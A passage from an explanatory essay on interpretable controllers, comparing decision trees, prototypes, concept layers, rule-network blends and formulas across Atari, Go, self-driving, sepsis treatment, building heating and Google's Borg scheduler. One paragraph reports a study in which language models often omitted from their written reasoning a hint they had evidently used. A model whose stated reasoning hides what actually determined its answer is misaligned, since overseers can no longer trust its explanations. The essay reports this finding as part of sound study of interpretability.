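Images make the problem much worse. The Atari agents that Qian and Zhao studied receive four frames of 84 × 84 pixels at a time, or 28,224 numbers. Suppose a frame is dark except for one bright pixel, the ball, and the controller only has to determine whether the ball is in the upper half. Each test of a dark pixel rules out a single position, so a tree that tests one pixel per node may need 3,528 tests, half the number of pixels in the frame, while a tree that has the ball's height as a variable needs only one.

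An oblique tree could answer with a single test that adds up all the pixels in the upper half. But that test has 3,528 weights, and it gives the wrong answer when another bright object appears.

A reader would learn very little from even a small tree over pixels. The rule "If the pixel in row 40, column 52 is bright, go left" is easy to follow, but that pixel may belong to the ball in one frame and to the paddle in the next. Rudin and colleagues make the same point about natural images, asking whether anyone would find a model interpretable because it used only a few pixels. They usually count sparsity, the use of few variables, as part of interpretability when the data are tables of meaningful variables, but not when they are images.

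Published comparisons often contain no tree result for pixels. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) lists VIPER's score as "N/A" on both of its pixel tasks, Pong and the driving game Car Racing. This doesn't show that VIPER was tested and failed, but it is consistent with their view that VIPER only works with few variables. Their VIPER scores on other tasks call for caution, because they report −423 on Lunar Lander, where the comparison of oblique trees reported 87 for the same method.

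### A detector in front of the tree

The usual remedy is to have another program turn the image into a list of objects, which the tree then takes as input. This is easy in Atari games because OCAtari, the tool that supplied the objects for Kohler and colleagues, can read their positions from the game's memory. On a real street there is no game memory to read, so a neural network has to find objects such as cyclists in the camera images.

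If the network misses a cyclist, the rule "brake if a cyclist is within ten metres" has no effect, and the tree does not show why the network missed them.

The arrangement is still easier to check than a single network that goes from pixels to steering. The items on the list have names, so an engineer can compare them with the video and measure how often the detector is wrong. After a crash, the engineer can find out whether the cyclist was missing from the list or the rule was bad. The 16 numbers in Qian and Zhao's trees can't be checked this way, and Qian and Zhao suggest using vision-language models, which process both images and text, to obtain features with a clear meaning.

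Rudin and colleagues say interpretability is probably unnecessary where people can verify or correct the output afterwards, as with software that outlines the chambers of the heart in a scan. This exception doesn't cover an opaque detector in a car, because people can verify a list of objects, but not several times a second in moving traffic. The survey also names a self-driving car's vision system as a case where opacity would be a problem, because after a crash nobody could say what had gone wrong.

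### What the current observation leaves out

In a single frame of Pong, a ball moving toward the paddle looks the same as one moving away, so Atari agents usually receive several frames at once. A tree that reads only the current observation can't recover information missing from it, however large the tree is.

Suppose a robot sees a green or red light at the start of a corridor and has to turn left at the far end if the light was green and right if it was red. When it reaches the far end, it can no longer see the light. If both colours are equally likely, any policy that reads only the current observation, whether a tree or a neural network, is right half the time on average. If the designer adds a variable that stores the colour of the light, a tree that tests only that variable is right every time.

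The designer can sometimes solve the problem by choosing what to store. In an insulin pump, the right dose for a given blood sugar reading may depend on how much earlier insulin is still active. The designer can store an estimate of that amount, which is a single number with a clear meaning, and a tree can test it like any other variable.

This works only if the designer knows what the controller will need to remember. Storing every observation isn't a good substitute, because if the corridor takes 100 steps and each observation has 180 variables, the tree would have about 18,000 candidate variables to split on.

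A recurrent neural network learns what information to store, but stores it as unlabeled numbers. Some researchers have converted such networks into finite-state machines, which have a limited number of memory states and fixed rules for moving between them. Vamshi and Yang object that the resulting explanations can also be opaque and that the methods work only with particular network designs.

### Go and chess

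Go is difficult because the value of a move depends on the replies to it, the replies to those, and so on. Memory is hardly a problem, because the board shows almost everything that matters.

A tree could in principle play Go perfectly, but nobody could compute or store it. Each of the 361 points on the board is empty, black or white, so at most 722 yes-or-no questions identify any position, and the leaf could hold the best move. However, the tree would have to cover about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions. Trees for large mazes also grow very quickly with the number of dimensions. In both cases, a proof that an optimal tree exists doesn't help someone who needs to read the tree.

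In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. It used neural networks to propose moves and evaluate positions, and a search procedure to look ahead. A person can read the line of play the search selects, but not why the network evaluated the position at the end of that line as it did. No known decision tree or short program plays Go as well.

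Chess is a less clear-cut case. Until 2020, the program Stockfish judged positions with a hand-written formula that used terms such as the value of the pieces and the safety of the king. With this formula it was already much stronger than any human player, and it became stronger still when its developers introduced a neural network for judging positions. Anyone could read the old formula, but nobody could have worked out the program's moves by hand, because it applied the formula to millions of positions per second. A policy built from readable parts may therefore not be readable when search combines them on that scale.

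Strong play doesn't guarantee reliability. In 2022, Tony Wang and colleagues trained an opponent to find weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. The opponent eventually won more than 97% of its games, mostly by getting KataGo to lose a large circular group of stones, and human players learned to use the same method. KataGo's excellent results against ordinary opponents had not revealed this flaw. A similar flaw in a high-stakes controller would be a strong reason to want a readable policy, but in Go no readable policy of similar strength exists.

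### Comparing a scene with examples

For images, Rudin and colleagues recommend neural networks that compare a new case with known examples, or that keep separate concepts in separate parts of the network. They say the definition of interpretability changes with the type of data, and that for visual data people may need a visual explanation.

Kenny, Tucker and Shah, in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*, applied the first idea to controllers in 2023. Their method, PW-Net, keeps most of a trained network but makes it choose actions by comparing the current state with a few prototypes, such as a typical picture of a left bend. The score for action i is

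$$a_i = \sum_j W_{ij} \,\log\frac{d_j^2 + 1}{d_j^2 + \varepsilon}$$

where d_j is the distance between the current state and prototype j, ε is a very small number, and the designer sets the weights W_ij by hand. The logarithm measures similarity. It is very large when the distance is close to zero, about 0.69 at a distance of 1, and about 0.11 at a distance of 3. A reader can therefore see that the car steers left because the scene resembles the left-bend prototype more than the others.

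Vamshi and Yang compared ways of choosing the prototypes on the two pixel tasks:

| Controller | Car Racing | Pong |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 219.6 | 12.1 |
| Prototypes chosen by people | 220.7 | 10.7 |
| Prototypes chosen by Vamshi and Yang's method | 220.9 | 15.0 |
| Prototypes learned together with the policy | −10.2 | 8.6 |
| Cluster centres as prototypes | −1.6 | −19.5 |

The controller performs about as well as the original network when its prototypes are well chosen, but it can hardly drive when they are chosen badly. The good result supports Rudin's claim that interpretability need not reduce performance. In *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Heterogeneous Energy Storage Systems* (2023), a prototype policy performed best in three of four cases, and prototypes that drew on human experience again did better than learned ones.

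But the prototypes replace only the network's final layer, which was already its simplest part. Vamshi and Yang assume that the original network consists of an encoder, which turns the image into roughly 100 numbers, and a final layer that calculates a weighted sum of them. The distances d_j are between these encodings, not between the images themselves. Two images may look to a person like left bends, but the encoder may place them close together because of the colour of the grass. To find out why it does so, researchers would have to study the encoder itself, as others did with the maze and Sokoban networks.

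Rudin and colleagues distinguish fully interpretable models, whose whole calculation people can understand, from partially interpretable ones. By that standard, a prototype controller is only partially interpretable. Its last step has no fidelity gap because that step is its own explanation, but this isn't true of the encoder.

Partial explanations can still help people. Kenny and colleagues report that in their user study, PW-Nets led to better-calibrated trust and better task performance than standard explanations or a black box. Vamshi and Yang ran a similar study with two groups of 25 people, only one of which saw prototypes. Both groups predicted whether a simulated car would drive safely in 20 scenes. The car drove safely in ten scenes from the normal game, and the groups gave similar ratings. It failed in the other ten, which had unfamiliar roads and red obstacles. In those scenes,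 the group without prototypes tended to overestimate the car's safety, while the group with prototypes was more sensitive to the danger.

Participants may have done well without understanding how the car decides. Every unfamiliar scene in the study was also dangerous, and the prototypes showed what normal driving looks like, so participants could simply distrust any scene that looked different. Including unfamiliar scenes that the car handled safely would have tested this. Still, a warning that a scene is unlike the training data would be useful to a real safety driver.

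### Concepts in a self-driving car

A concept bottleneck is a layer in which each value stands for a named concept, and the controller must base its decisions on those values. The agents that exposed the flaw in Pong had such a layer, with distances between objects as the concepts. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes a version for a real car, developed by Eoin Kenny, who also led the work on PW-Net, with colleagues at MIT and the self-driving company Motional. The work appeared in *Nature* in September 2026.

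Their module, CW-Net, sits in the middle of the neural network that plans the car's path. It identifies concepts such as "close to cyclist", and the last part of the planner must use these concepts to choose a path. The researchers trained the module on 130 million labelled examples and designed it to reproduce the original planner's decisions, so that the car would drive as before.

In tests on a private track, the car always stopped for a cyclist, but only because a separate emergency brake activated when it got too close. The safety driver assumed that the car had detected the cyclist, but the concepts on the display showed that the planner had not taken the cyclist into account and had chosen a path that would have led to a collision. A driver who knows this can slow down or take over earlier, and an engineer knows what to fix.

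This is the best evidence so far that partial interpretability can reveal a serious fault in a high-stakes controller that is much too complex for a small tree. The controller's behaviour looked correct, as did that of the wall-following agent in DistShift. MIT News also reports that the explanations significantly improved predictions in larger online studies based on real driving in Las Vegas, but gives no figures.

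The method has limits that a small tree on reliable measurements doesn't have. A neural network identifies the concepts and can get them wrong. The display also covers only concepts that somebody thought of and labelled, so if the planner brakes because of something else, such as an unusual shadow, the driver may see nothing that explains it.

### Rules mixed with a network

Another approach is to use readable rules where they work and a network where they don't. Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, trained both at once on three Atari games. The rules read a list of objects and the network reads pixels. The probability of each action is then

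$$\pi(a \mid s) = \beta \,\pi_{\text{network}}(a \mid s) + (1-\beta)\,\pi_{\text{rules}}(a \mid s)$$

where β is between 0 and 1 and depends on the state. In Kangaroo, the player climbs ladders to reach a captured joey while monkeys attack. One of the rules is to go right if there is a ladder to the right on the same floor. Other rules set β, and they give more weight to the network when a monkey or a thrown coconut is close.

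Rules of this kind can refer to "a monkey" without naming a particular one, so they avoid the explosion of leaves in the example with ten enemies. Shindo and colleagues report these scores, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is a human player:

| Agent | Kangaroo | Seaquest | Donkey Kong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network (DQN) | 98.4 | 61.3 | 3.5 |
| Network (PPO) | 26.1 | 14.8 | 28.4 |
| Logic rules only (NUDGE) | 112.1 | −3.6 | 1.7 |
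| Tree program (INTERPRETER) | 64.4 | 20.8 | 25.1 |
| Rules and network (BlendRL) | 474.4 | 94.7 | 48.4 |

The mixture did best in all three games. In Seaquest, the PPO network learned to shoot sharks but never surfaced for oxygen, while BlendRL used its rules to decide when to surface and its network to shoot. The tree program beat the PPO network in Seaquest but not the DQN network, so here too the comparison depends on the baseline network.

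When Shindo and colleagues removed the enemies from Kangaroo and Seaquest and the barrels from Donkey Kong, the PPO network scored zero in all three games. BlendRL still scored because its rules could guide the agent even when there were no enemies to fight.

However, the readable rules don't always determine the action. Suppose β is 0.8, the rules give "up" a probability of 0.9 and "left" 0.1, and the network gives the reverse. The agent then goes up with a probability of only 0.26, so a reader who looked only at the rules would expect the wrong action. Shindo and colleagues mention a version that uses either the rules alone or the network alone, depending on whether β is above 0.5. With that version, the rules would at least be an exact description whenever they are used.

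The network would still take over when an enemy is close, which is when mistakes do the most harm. Shindo and colleagues explain its choices with heat maps, which have the weaknesses of other saliency maps. This division is sensible for a game, but in an insulin pump with a similar design, the readable rules might cover periods when blood sugar is stable and leave dangerous drops to the network. An engineer would probably want readable rules to limit what the network can do in an emergency instead.

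### Programs written by language models

GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, wrote BlendRL's rules, given a description of the task, a description of the objects and an example set of rules. It also wrote the Python functions that check conditions such as "close by". Training then adjusted the weight of each rule.

This could reduce the search needed to find readable policies, because a language model can propose a sensible program instead of finding it by trial and error. A tree learner starts with no information that a submarine needs oxygen. But the published table doesn't report results for GPT-4o's rules alone. Shindo and colleagues also deliberately left some facts out of the description, such as the player's ability to punch monkeys, to test whether the network would learn them. The results therefore don't show how well a complete program from GPT-4o would have played.

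For games that need planning, a language model can write a simulator rather than a policy. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind had a model turn the rules of ten board and card games into Python code, which a search procedure used to look ahead. In nine of the ten games, this did at least as well as asking the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro for moves directly. People can read and test the code for the rules, which makes mistakes about the game easier to find. But as with Stockfish, the choice of move still comes from a search too large to follow by hand. The comparison also didn't include specialised neural players such as AlphaGo's successors.

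There is no tree substitute for general-purpose agents built on language models. Such an agent may read an email, search the web and write a program within one task, so there is no fixed list of variables for a tree to test or actions to put in its leaves. Many of these agents write out their reasoning before they act, which provides a partial explanation. This text is closer to the decision than a surrogate tree, because the model reads it while generating the rest of its output and it can affect what the model does next. But the text may leave out what determined the decision. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answers to test questions. In cases where the model had evidently used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. The figures may differ for later models, but an operator can't tell from a plausible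 explanation what it leaves out.

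## Choosing a controller in medicine, buildings and computing infrastructure

Many high-stakes controllers set drug doses, room temperatures or server loads from at most a few dozen named measurements, with minutes or hours between decisions. Small decision trees suit these problems well. But nobody can experiment freely on patients or occupied buildings, so it is hard to find out how well any policy works there, interpretable or not.

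Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, point out that real systems rarely come with a good simulator. A learner often has to rely on records of the previous controller, and one time step can last from an hour to several months. The records seldom show dangerous states, because the previous controller usually avoided them. Operators also want to understand what a policy is trying to do and why it failed. Some real problems are large, such as one of the paper's examples, the cooling system of a Google data centre, which has many sensors and controls.

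### Sepsis and the AI Clinician

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat the resulting drop in blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, and must repeatedly decide how much of each to give. In 2018, Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a policy for choosing these doses, trained on intensive care records. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) describes how it works. A clustering algorithm sorts patients into 750 states, and a second algorithm, policy iteration, finds which of 25 treatments has the highest estimated value in each state. Each treatment combines one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels.

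The AI Clinician's policy is a table with 750 rows, not a neural network. The table describes the policy exactly, but a doctor would struggle to read it because each row stands for a group of broadly similar patients rather than a condition such as low blood pressure.

### Estimating a policy's value from old records

Researchers couldn't let the AI Clinician treat patients just to see what happened, so they estimated its value from patients whom doctors had already treated. The usual method, weighted importance sampling, gives each patient i a weight and averages the returns:

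$$w_i = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doctors}}(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad \hat J(\pi) = \frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here G_i is the patient's return, which is high for survival and low for death. Patients get more weight if their doctors did what π would have done. If π always picks a single action, one disagreement gives a patient a weight of zero.

Few patients may be left after that. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer sepsis model on the records of 6,928 patients. The model's recommendations matched the doctors' decisions 67.6% of the time for fluid volume and 90.5% of the time for vasopressors. If the matches were independent, the chance of matching on both for three days (18 decisions, one every four hours) would be (0.676 × 0.905)¹⁸, or about 0.00014,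 which is about one patient in 6,928. Real matches aren't independent, and researchers can soften a policy so that one disagreement doesn't remove a patient entirely. But the estimate can still depend on a small and unusual part of the data.

Evaluating a policy by weighting past patients according to how well their treatment matches it can make a terrible policy look good. Suppose 80 of 100 patients are stable, get no treatment and survive. Doctors treat the other 20, who are critically ill, and half of them die, so overall survival is 90%. A policy that never treats anyone matches the doctors' decisions only for the 80 stable patients. The other 20 get a weight of zero, so the policy's estimated survival is 100%. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) warns of this problem and therefore doesn't use such estimates.

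The policy "never treat anyone" is a decision tree with a single leaf, and any doctor who read it would reject it. A neural policy might withhold treatment only from certain critically ill patients, and an engineer would have to think of testing the policy on those patients to discover this. The formula works the same way for trees and networks because it uses only the probabilities that a policy gives to each action.

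Rare treatments also cause trouble during training. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) reports a criticism from 2019 that Q-learning may recommend dangerous treatments for severely ill patients. The common treatments have reliably poor results in this group, while a rare one may look good by luck. Suppose every treatment gives a patient a 60% chance of survival. If only five patients received a certain treatment, there is a 34% chance that at least four survived, making it look at least 80% effective. With ten such rare treatments, it is almost certain that at least one looks that good.

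The AI Clinician's developers answered their critics in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They saw no sign that their policy favoured the least sick patients. But they agreed that the records provide little evidence where the policy and the doctors disagree, whichever was right, and that the estimate may be biased.

Later methods rely on similar estimates. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) presents a neural successor, AI Clinician II, which scored higher than both the doctors and the original AI Clinician on three estimators. For one estimator, the researchers had to limit each patient's statistical weight to between 10⁻³⁰ and 10¹⁰. All three estimators also used the same records, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate studies would be.

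For sepsis, nobody can yet say how much worse a decision tree would perform than a neural network. The difference between a good tree and a good network could easily be smaller than the error in estimating either one's performance.

### Policies that stay close to what doctors do

One way around the problem is to imitate doctors' decisions without trying to improve on them. *POETREE* (Pace, Chan and van der Schaar, 2022) fits trees to decisions about whether to order a brain scan for people in an Alzheimer's study and whether to give antibiotics in intensive care. Neither task involves choosing sepsis doses. A POETREE tree also has a memory, because each leaf holds a list of numbers that the tree receives as input at the patient's next visit. These numbers have no labels, but if the tree passes on only the list from its most probable leaf, a reader can interpret the memory as the leaf the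 patient reached last time.

Five UK clinicians rated how well they could understand each model. The accuracy figures are the chance that a model ranks a random case in which the doctor acted above one in which the doctor didn't, so guessing scores 0.5:

| Model | Clinicians' rating out of 10 | Brain scans | Antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree without memory | 9.3 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| POETREE | 8.3 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
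| Recurrent neural network | 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.67 |

POETREE did at least as well as the network, so readability apparently didn't reduce performance here, though 0.68 is a modest score. The tree without memory was the easiest to understand, but it did no better than guessing on antibiotics.

Such a tree can help a hospital review its own practice. In 8.4% of visits, POETREE gave a probability of at least 90% that the doctor would order a scan, but the doctor didn't. Some of these omissions may be mistakes, and in others the doctor may have known something that wasn't in the data. The tree can't separate the two, because its training didn't include whether the scans helped anyone.

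*Accountability in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Hüyük and colleagues, 2023) describes a controller designed to improve outcomes, but only where similar past cases exist. For each possible action, the controller looks for a weighted mix of past cases that closely matches the current situation, and it rules out the action if no mix comes close enough. If the mix is 70% of one case and 30% of another, the action's estimated value is 70% of the first outcome plus 30% of the second. Doctors can look up the cases behind a recommendation, but the measure of similarity comes from a learned model they can't easily read.

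### Advice that physicians change

The model that Sivaraman and colleagues tested also compares patients. It encodes each patient with a neural network and recommends whichever of 12 treatments has the lowest estimated death rate among similar patients. Overall, its estimated value was 2.97 points above that of the doctors (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61), on a scale that combines survival with changes in the severity of illness. A hospital that looked only at this average would miss the result for complex cases, where the reasonable treatments varied widely. In those cases, the estimate was 1.43 points below the doctors, with an interval from −4.21 to 1.83.

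The researchers then gave 228 critical care physicians up to six complex written cases each, most of them with advice from the model. A panel of five experts had decided beforehand which treatments were optimal:

| Advice shown | Physicians chose an optimal treatment | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
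| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three kinds of advice made a statistically significant difference compared with no advice. But physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than the recommendations. When the advice was poor, they often chose a slightly different dose, and these treatments were optimal much more often than treatments far from the recommendation.

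The policy that affects the patient is therefore the physician and the software together. A decision tree could describe the software exactly without showing how physicians use its advice. The experiment varied the form of the advice but didn't test whether physicians do better when they can read the model's reasoning.

### Heating a building with a tree

Buildings are easier to study because engineers can simulate them reasonably well. *Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (An, Ding and Du, 2024) starts with a controller that uses a learned model of how a building warms and cools. Every 15 minutes, the controller tests 1,000 random plans on the model and carries out the first step of the best one. Because the plans are random, it could react very differently to the same conditions. At one point in a simulated day, its chances of setting the heating to 15 °C and to 22 °C were each above 10%.

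An and colleagues ran this controller many times on each state in a set, recorded its most frequent choice for each, and fitted a distilled tree to the results. The tree has six inputs: indoor and outdoor temperature, humidity, wind, sunshine and the number of people in the zone. They then checked whether the tree followed two rules: it must choose a setpoint above the current temperature if a zone is too cold, and below it if the zone is too warm.

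This check is simple for a tree. Suppose the comfort range starts at 20 °C, and a leaf that handles zones between 16 and 18 °C sets the heating to 17 °C. A zone at 17.5 °C is too cold but would get no heat, so the leaf fails, and the program replaces the leaf's setpoint with the middle of the comfort range. As printed, however, the algorithm checks only leaves whose whole range lies outside the comfort range. A leaf for 19 to 21 °C also handles cold zones, so the promised 100% guarantee requires checking such leaves too.

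The researchers tested the trees in a simulated five-zone building in January. Energy savings are per month, compared with the building's standard rule-based controller:

| | Pittsburgh | Tucson |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes in the tree | 1,199 | 3,291 |
| Leaves corrected because they might not heat a cold zone | 0 | 88 |
| States from which the zone stays comfortable for the next step | 94.6% | 95.1% |
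| Energy saved by CLUE, an earlier black-box method | 129.6 kWh | 32.5 kWh |
| Energy saved by the tree | 149.6 kWh | 71.8 kWh |

The Tucson tree is a good argument for verification, since 88 of its leaves, about 5%, were faulty and nobody would have found them all by reading it.

An and colleagues report that their method increases energy savings by 68.4%, which is roughly the average of a 15% increase in Pittsburgh and a 121% increase in Tucson. The two trees' combined savings are about 37% higher than CLUE's. Much of the gain may come from removing the original controller's randomness, so the result does not show that trees are better at heating buildings. Engineers could remove the randomness without a tree by running the original controller several times and using its most frequent choice. This takes about 17 seconds, which is fast enough for a decision every 15 minutes.

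The 95% figure also covers only one step ahead. An and colleagues argue that checking one step is equivalent to checking any number of steps. That is true if no comfortable state ever leads to an uncomfortable one, but here about 5% of comfortable states do. If each step carried an independent 5% risk, a zone would have an 87% chance of leaving the comfort range at least once in a ten-hour day.

A tree with 1,199 nodes is too large to read, but the trees probably don't need to be that large. Their performance stopped improving after about 100 training examples, and a tree fitted to 100 examples can't have more than 100 leaves. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* uses even smaller trees, with 3, 7, 15 or 31 decision nodes. They control a simulated heat pump using the hour, the indoor and outdoor temperatures and the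 lowest comfortable temperature. Training adds each node where the tree differs most from the network it copies. With enough nodes, the trees came close to the network's reward over a 14-day test. Daikin, which makes heat pumps, funded the work. Both studies used only simulations, so they don't show how well the trees would work with faulty sensors or open windows.

### Google's readable scheduling rule

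In computing, a readable rule has already replaced an older one at very large scale. Google's scheduler, Borg, assigns jobs to machines, and a machine may run out of memory while part of its processor capacity is still free. AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program and keep versions that score well, found a better rule for choosing the machine. For each machine with room for the job, let c be the share of its free processor capacity that the job needs, and m the same share for memory. The scheduler picks the machine with the highest score:

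$$\text{score} = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

Here are the scores for a job that needs 2 processor cores and 4 GB of memory:

| Free on the machine | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cores, 40 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 |
| 4 cores, 8 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| 2.5 cores, 40 GB | 0.8 | 0.1 | −9.0 |

The last machine would have 36 GB of memory left but only half a core, so few jobs could use that memory. An engineer can see from the one-line formula that its two fractions penalise this imbalance and that c + m favours machines with plenty of room.

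Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the rule had been in use for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Nobody could have calculated that figure from the formula. Engineers tested the rule in a simulator with past workloads, then measured its effect in use.

Google says it chose AlphaEvolve over deep reinforcement learning because the resulting code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. This strongly supports Rudin's position, since Google can train very large networks and would have lost money by choosing a worse rule. But it hasn't published the neural alternative's score, so outsiders can't tell how much effort went into that option. The task also suited interpretable code, because the rule needs only two numbers per machine and can't assign a job to a machine without enough room, since Borg has already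 excluded those machines.

AlphaEvolve itself is far from readable, but this doesn't matter to an operator because only the formula makes the decisions. A later update, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), describes similar work on rules for storing data. It also reports that, for a planning problem in electricity grids, AlphaEvolve improved a neural network instead of replacing it with a formula. The network then found workable solutions over 88% of the time, up from 14%. Engineers can check each solution against the grid's limits before using it, so they have less need to understand how the network works.

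In 2018, Google also let neural networks directly control the cooling in several of its data centres. Safety limits restricted their actions, and operators could take over at any time.

### Should validated outcomes be enough?

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine shouldn't insist on interpretable models. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody fully understands lithium's effect on mood. Plausible theories have also led doctors to use harmful treatments. London therefore asked for careful evidence that a system is accurate and useful. In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued that current explanation methods can't show whether an individual decision is right, and recommended thorough validation instead.

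Rudin agrees with much of this criticism because it applies mainly to post-hoc explanations. The remaining disagreement is about how far people can rely on validation. Rudin and colleagues answer that performance figures can mislead too. They cite models that rank embryos for in vitro fertilisation. A reported accuracy score was too high because the test included many obvious cases, and clinics were using such models without randomised trials. They argue that if people can't trust the figures, they need to see how the model produces its outputs.

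London's argument is strongest when a good trial exists. A black box that saved lives in a large randomised trial would be a better choice than a readable tree that had not been tested in one. But the sepsis policies discussed above have been tested only on past records and written cases, which is far less evidence than a new drug needs.

Even a good trial can miss rare faults. If a controller makes a fatal mistake in one patient in 2,000, a trial in which it treats 1,000 patients has a 61% chance of missing it. Someone reading a small tree might find the mistake, and a solver could find it if someone had specified the right property. Engineers may also retrain a controller after its trial, whereas a drug stays the same. Old test results may then be a poor guide to the retrained network's behavior, as with the taxi networks that behaved identically on five jobs and differently on six. Reading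 a tree still can't replace a trial, because the tree doesn't show how patients respond to its doses.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output and use it appropriately (Article 13), but it doesn't require them to be interpretable by construction. The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its limits and, where applicable, its ability to explain its output. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it goes wrong, and ignore its output or stop it. They must also know about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

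A small tree would make several of these duties easier to meet. But Article 14 mentions available interpretation tools, which suggests that a network with post-hoc explanations can also comply. Neither article requires the provider to look for an interpretable model first, so the Act doesn't impose Rudin's burden of proof.

These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses listed in the Act itself, such as safety components of critical infrastructure. The later one is for AI in products that already had EU safety rules, a group that included medical devices in the Act as passed in 2024. Software that recommends sepsis treatments would probably be high-risk. An ordinary heating controller or job scheduler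 probably wouldn't be, unless its purpose was to protect people or equipment.

American law encourages but does not require transparency in software that advises doctors. Some of this software is exempt from regulation as a medical device, but only if doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. No major regulator appears to require a controller to be a decision tree, a formula or any other model that people can read.

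### Working through one choice

An operator could still adopt Rudin's rule voluntarily. Suppose a supplier offers the manager of a care home a neural network to control the heating. The network may save energy, but a cold bedroom can be dangerous for a frail resident.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues advise that average return isn't enough, so the manager should begin by having the test report energy use, hours below 18 °C and the result for the worst bedroom separately. Otherwise a controller could make up for one freezing bedroom by saving energy in the others.

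The next step is to train some serious interpretable competitors:

- the existing rule-based controller, properly adjusted
- trees with 7, 15 and 31 decision nodes, both distilled and directly trained, with several random starts each
- a short program or formula, which a language model could help to write

Every controller compared with the network should get the same measurements and as much tuning. To choose the size limit, the manager could ask staff to find mistakes planted in trees of different sizes, and rule out sizes at which they miss too many. The engineers should also use a simplified model of the building to estimate how often their training method fails to find good small trees. A model with 20 indoor temperatures, 10 outdoor temperatures and 24 hours has 4,800 states, few enough for an exact solver to produce trees they can compare with the method's.

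The manager has to decide what shortfall to tolerate before seeing the results. The limits might be no additional hours below 18 °C and no more than 100 kWh a month of extra energy use. Suppose the engineers run the best tree and the network through the same 30 simulated winters, and the tree uses an average of 60 kWh a month more, with a 95% confidence interval of 30 to 90. The network is clearly more efficient, but the manager should still choose the tree because even the upper end of the interval is below 100. If the interval went from −20 to 140, the engineers would need to run more simulations before the manager could decide.

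The winning tree then needs to be checked with a solver, read by someone who didn't build it, and tried in a few rooms with the old controller ready to take over.

A network would be justified if it prevented cold hours that occurred under every readable policy, but the engineers should first find out how it does this. Perhaps it uses the weather forecast to heat bedrooms before a cold night. A tree might do the same with one more variable, the lowest temperature forecast for the next 12 hours. If the network still performs better than the improved tree, and also does so in a trial in real rooms, the manager has good reason to use it. The supplier should publish the best tree's results next to the network's, and a simple rule should override the network whenever a bedroom is too cold and the network doesn't turn up the heating.

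For sepsis, the same procedure fails at the step of measuring the shortfall. In complex cases, the interval runs from −4.21 to 1.83, so the model could be better or worse than the doctors. A hospital couldn't use such records to show that a tree is good enough, or a supplier to show that a network is necessary. Until a trial compares them, the doctors should keep making the decisions.
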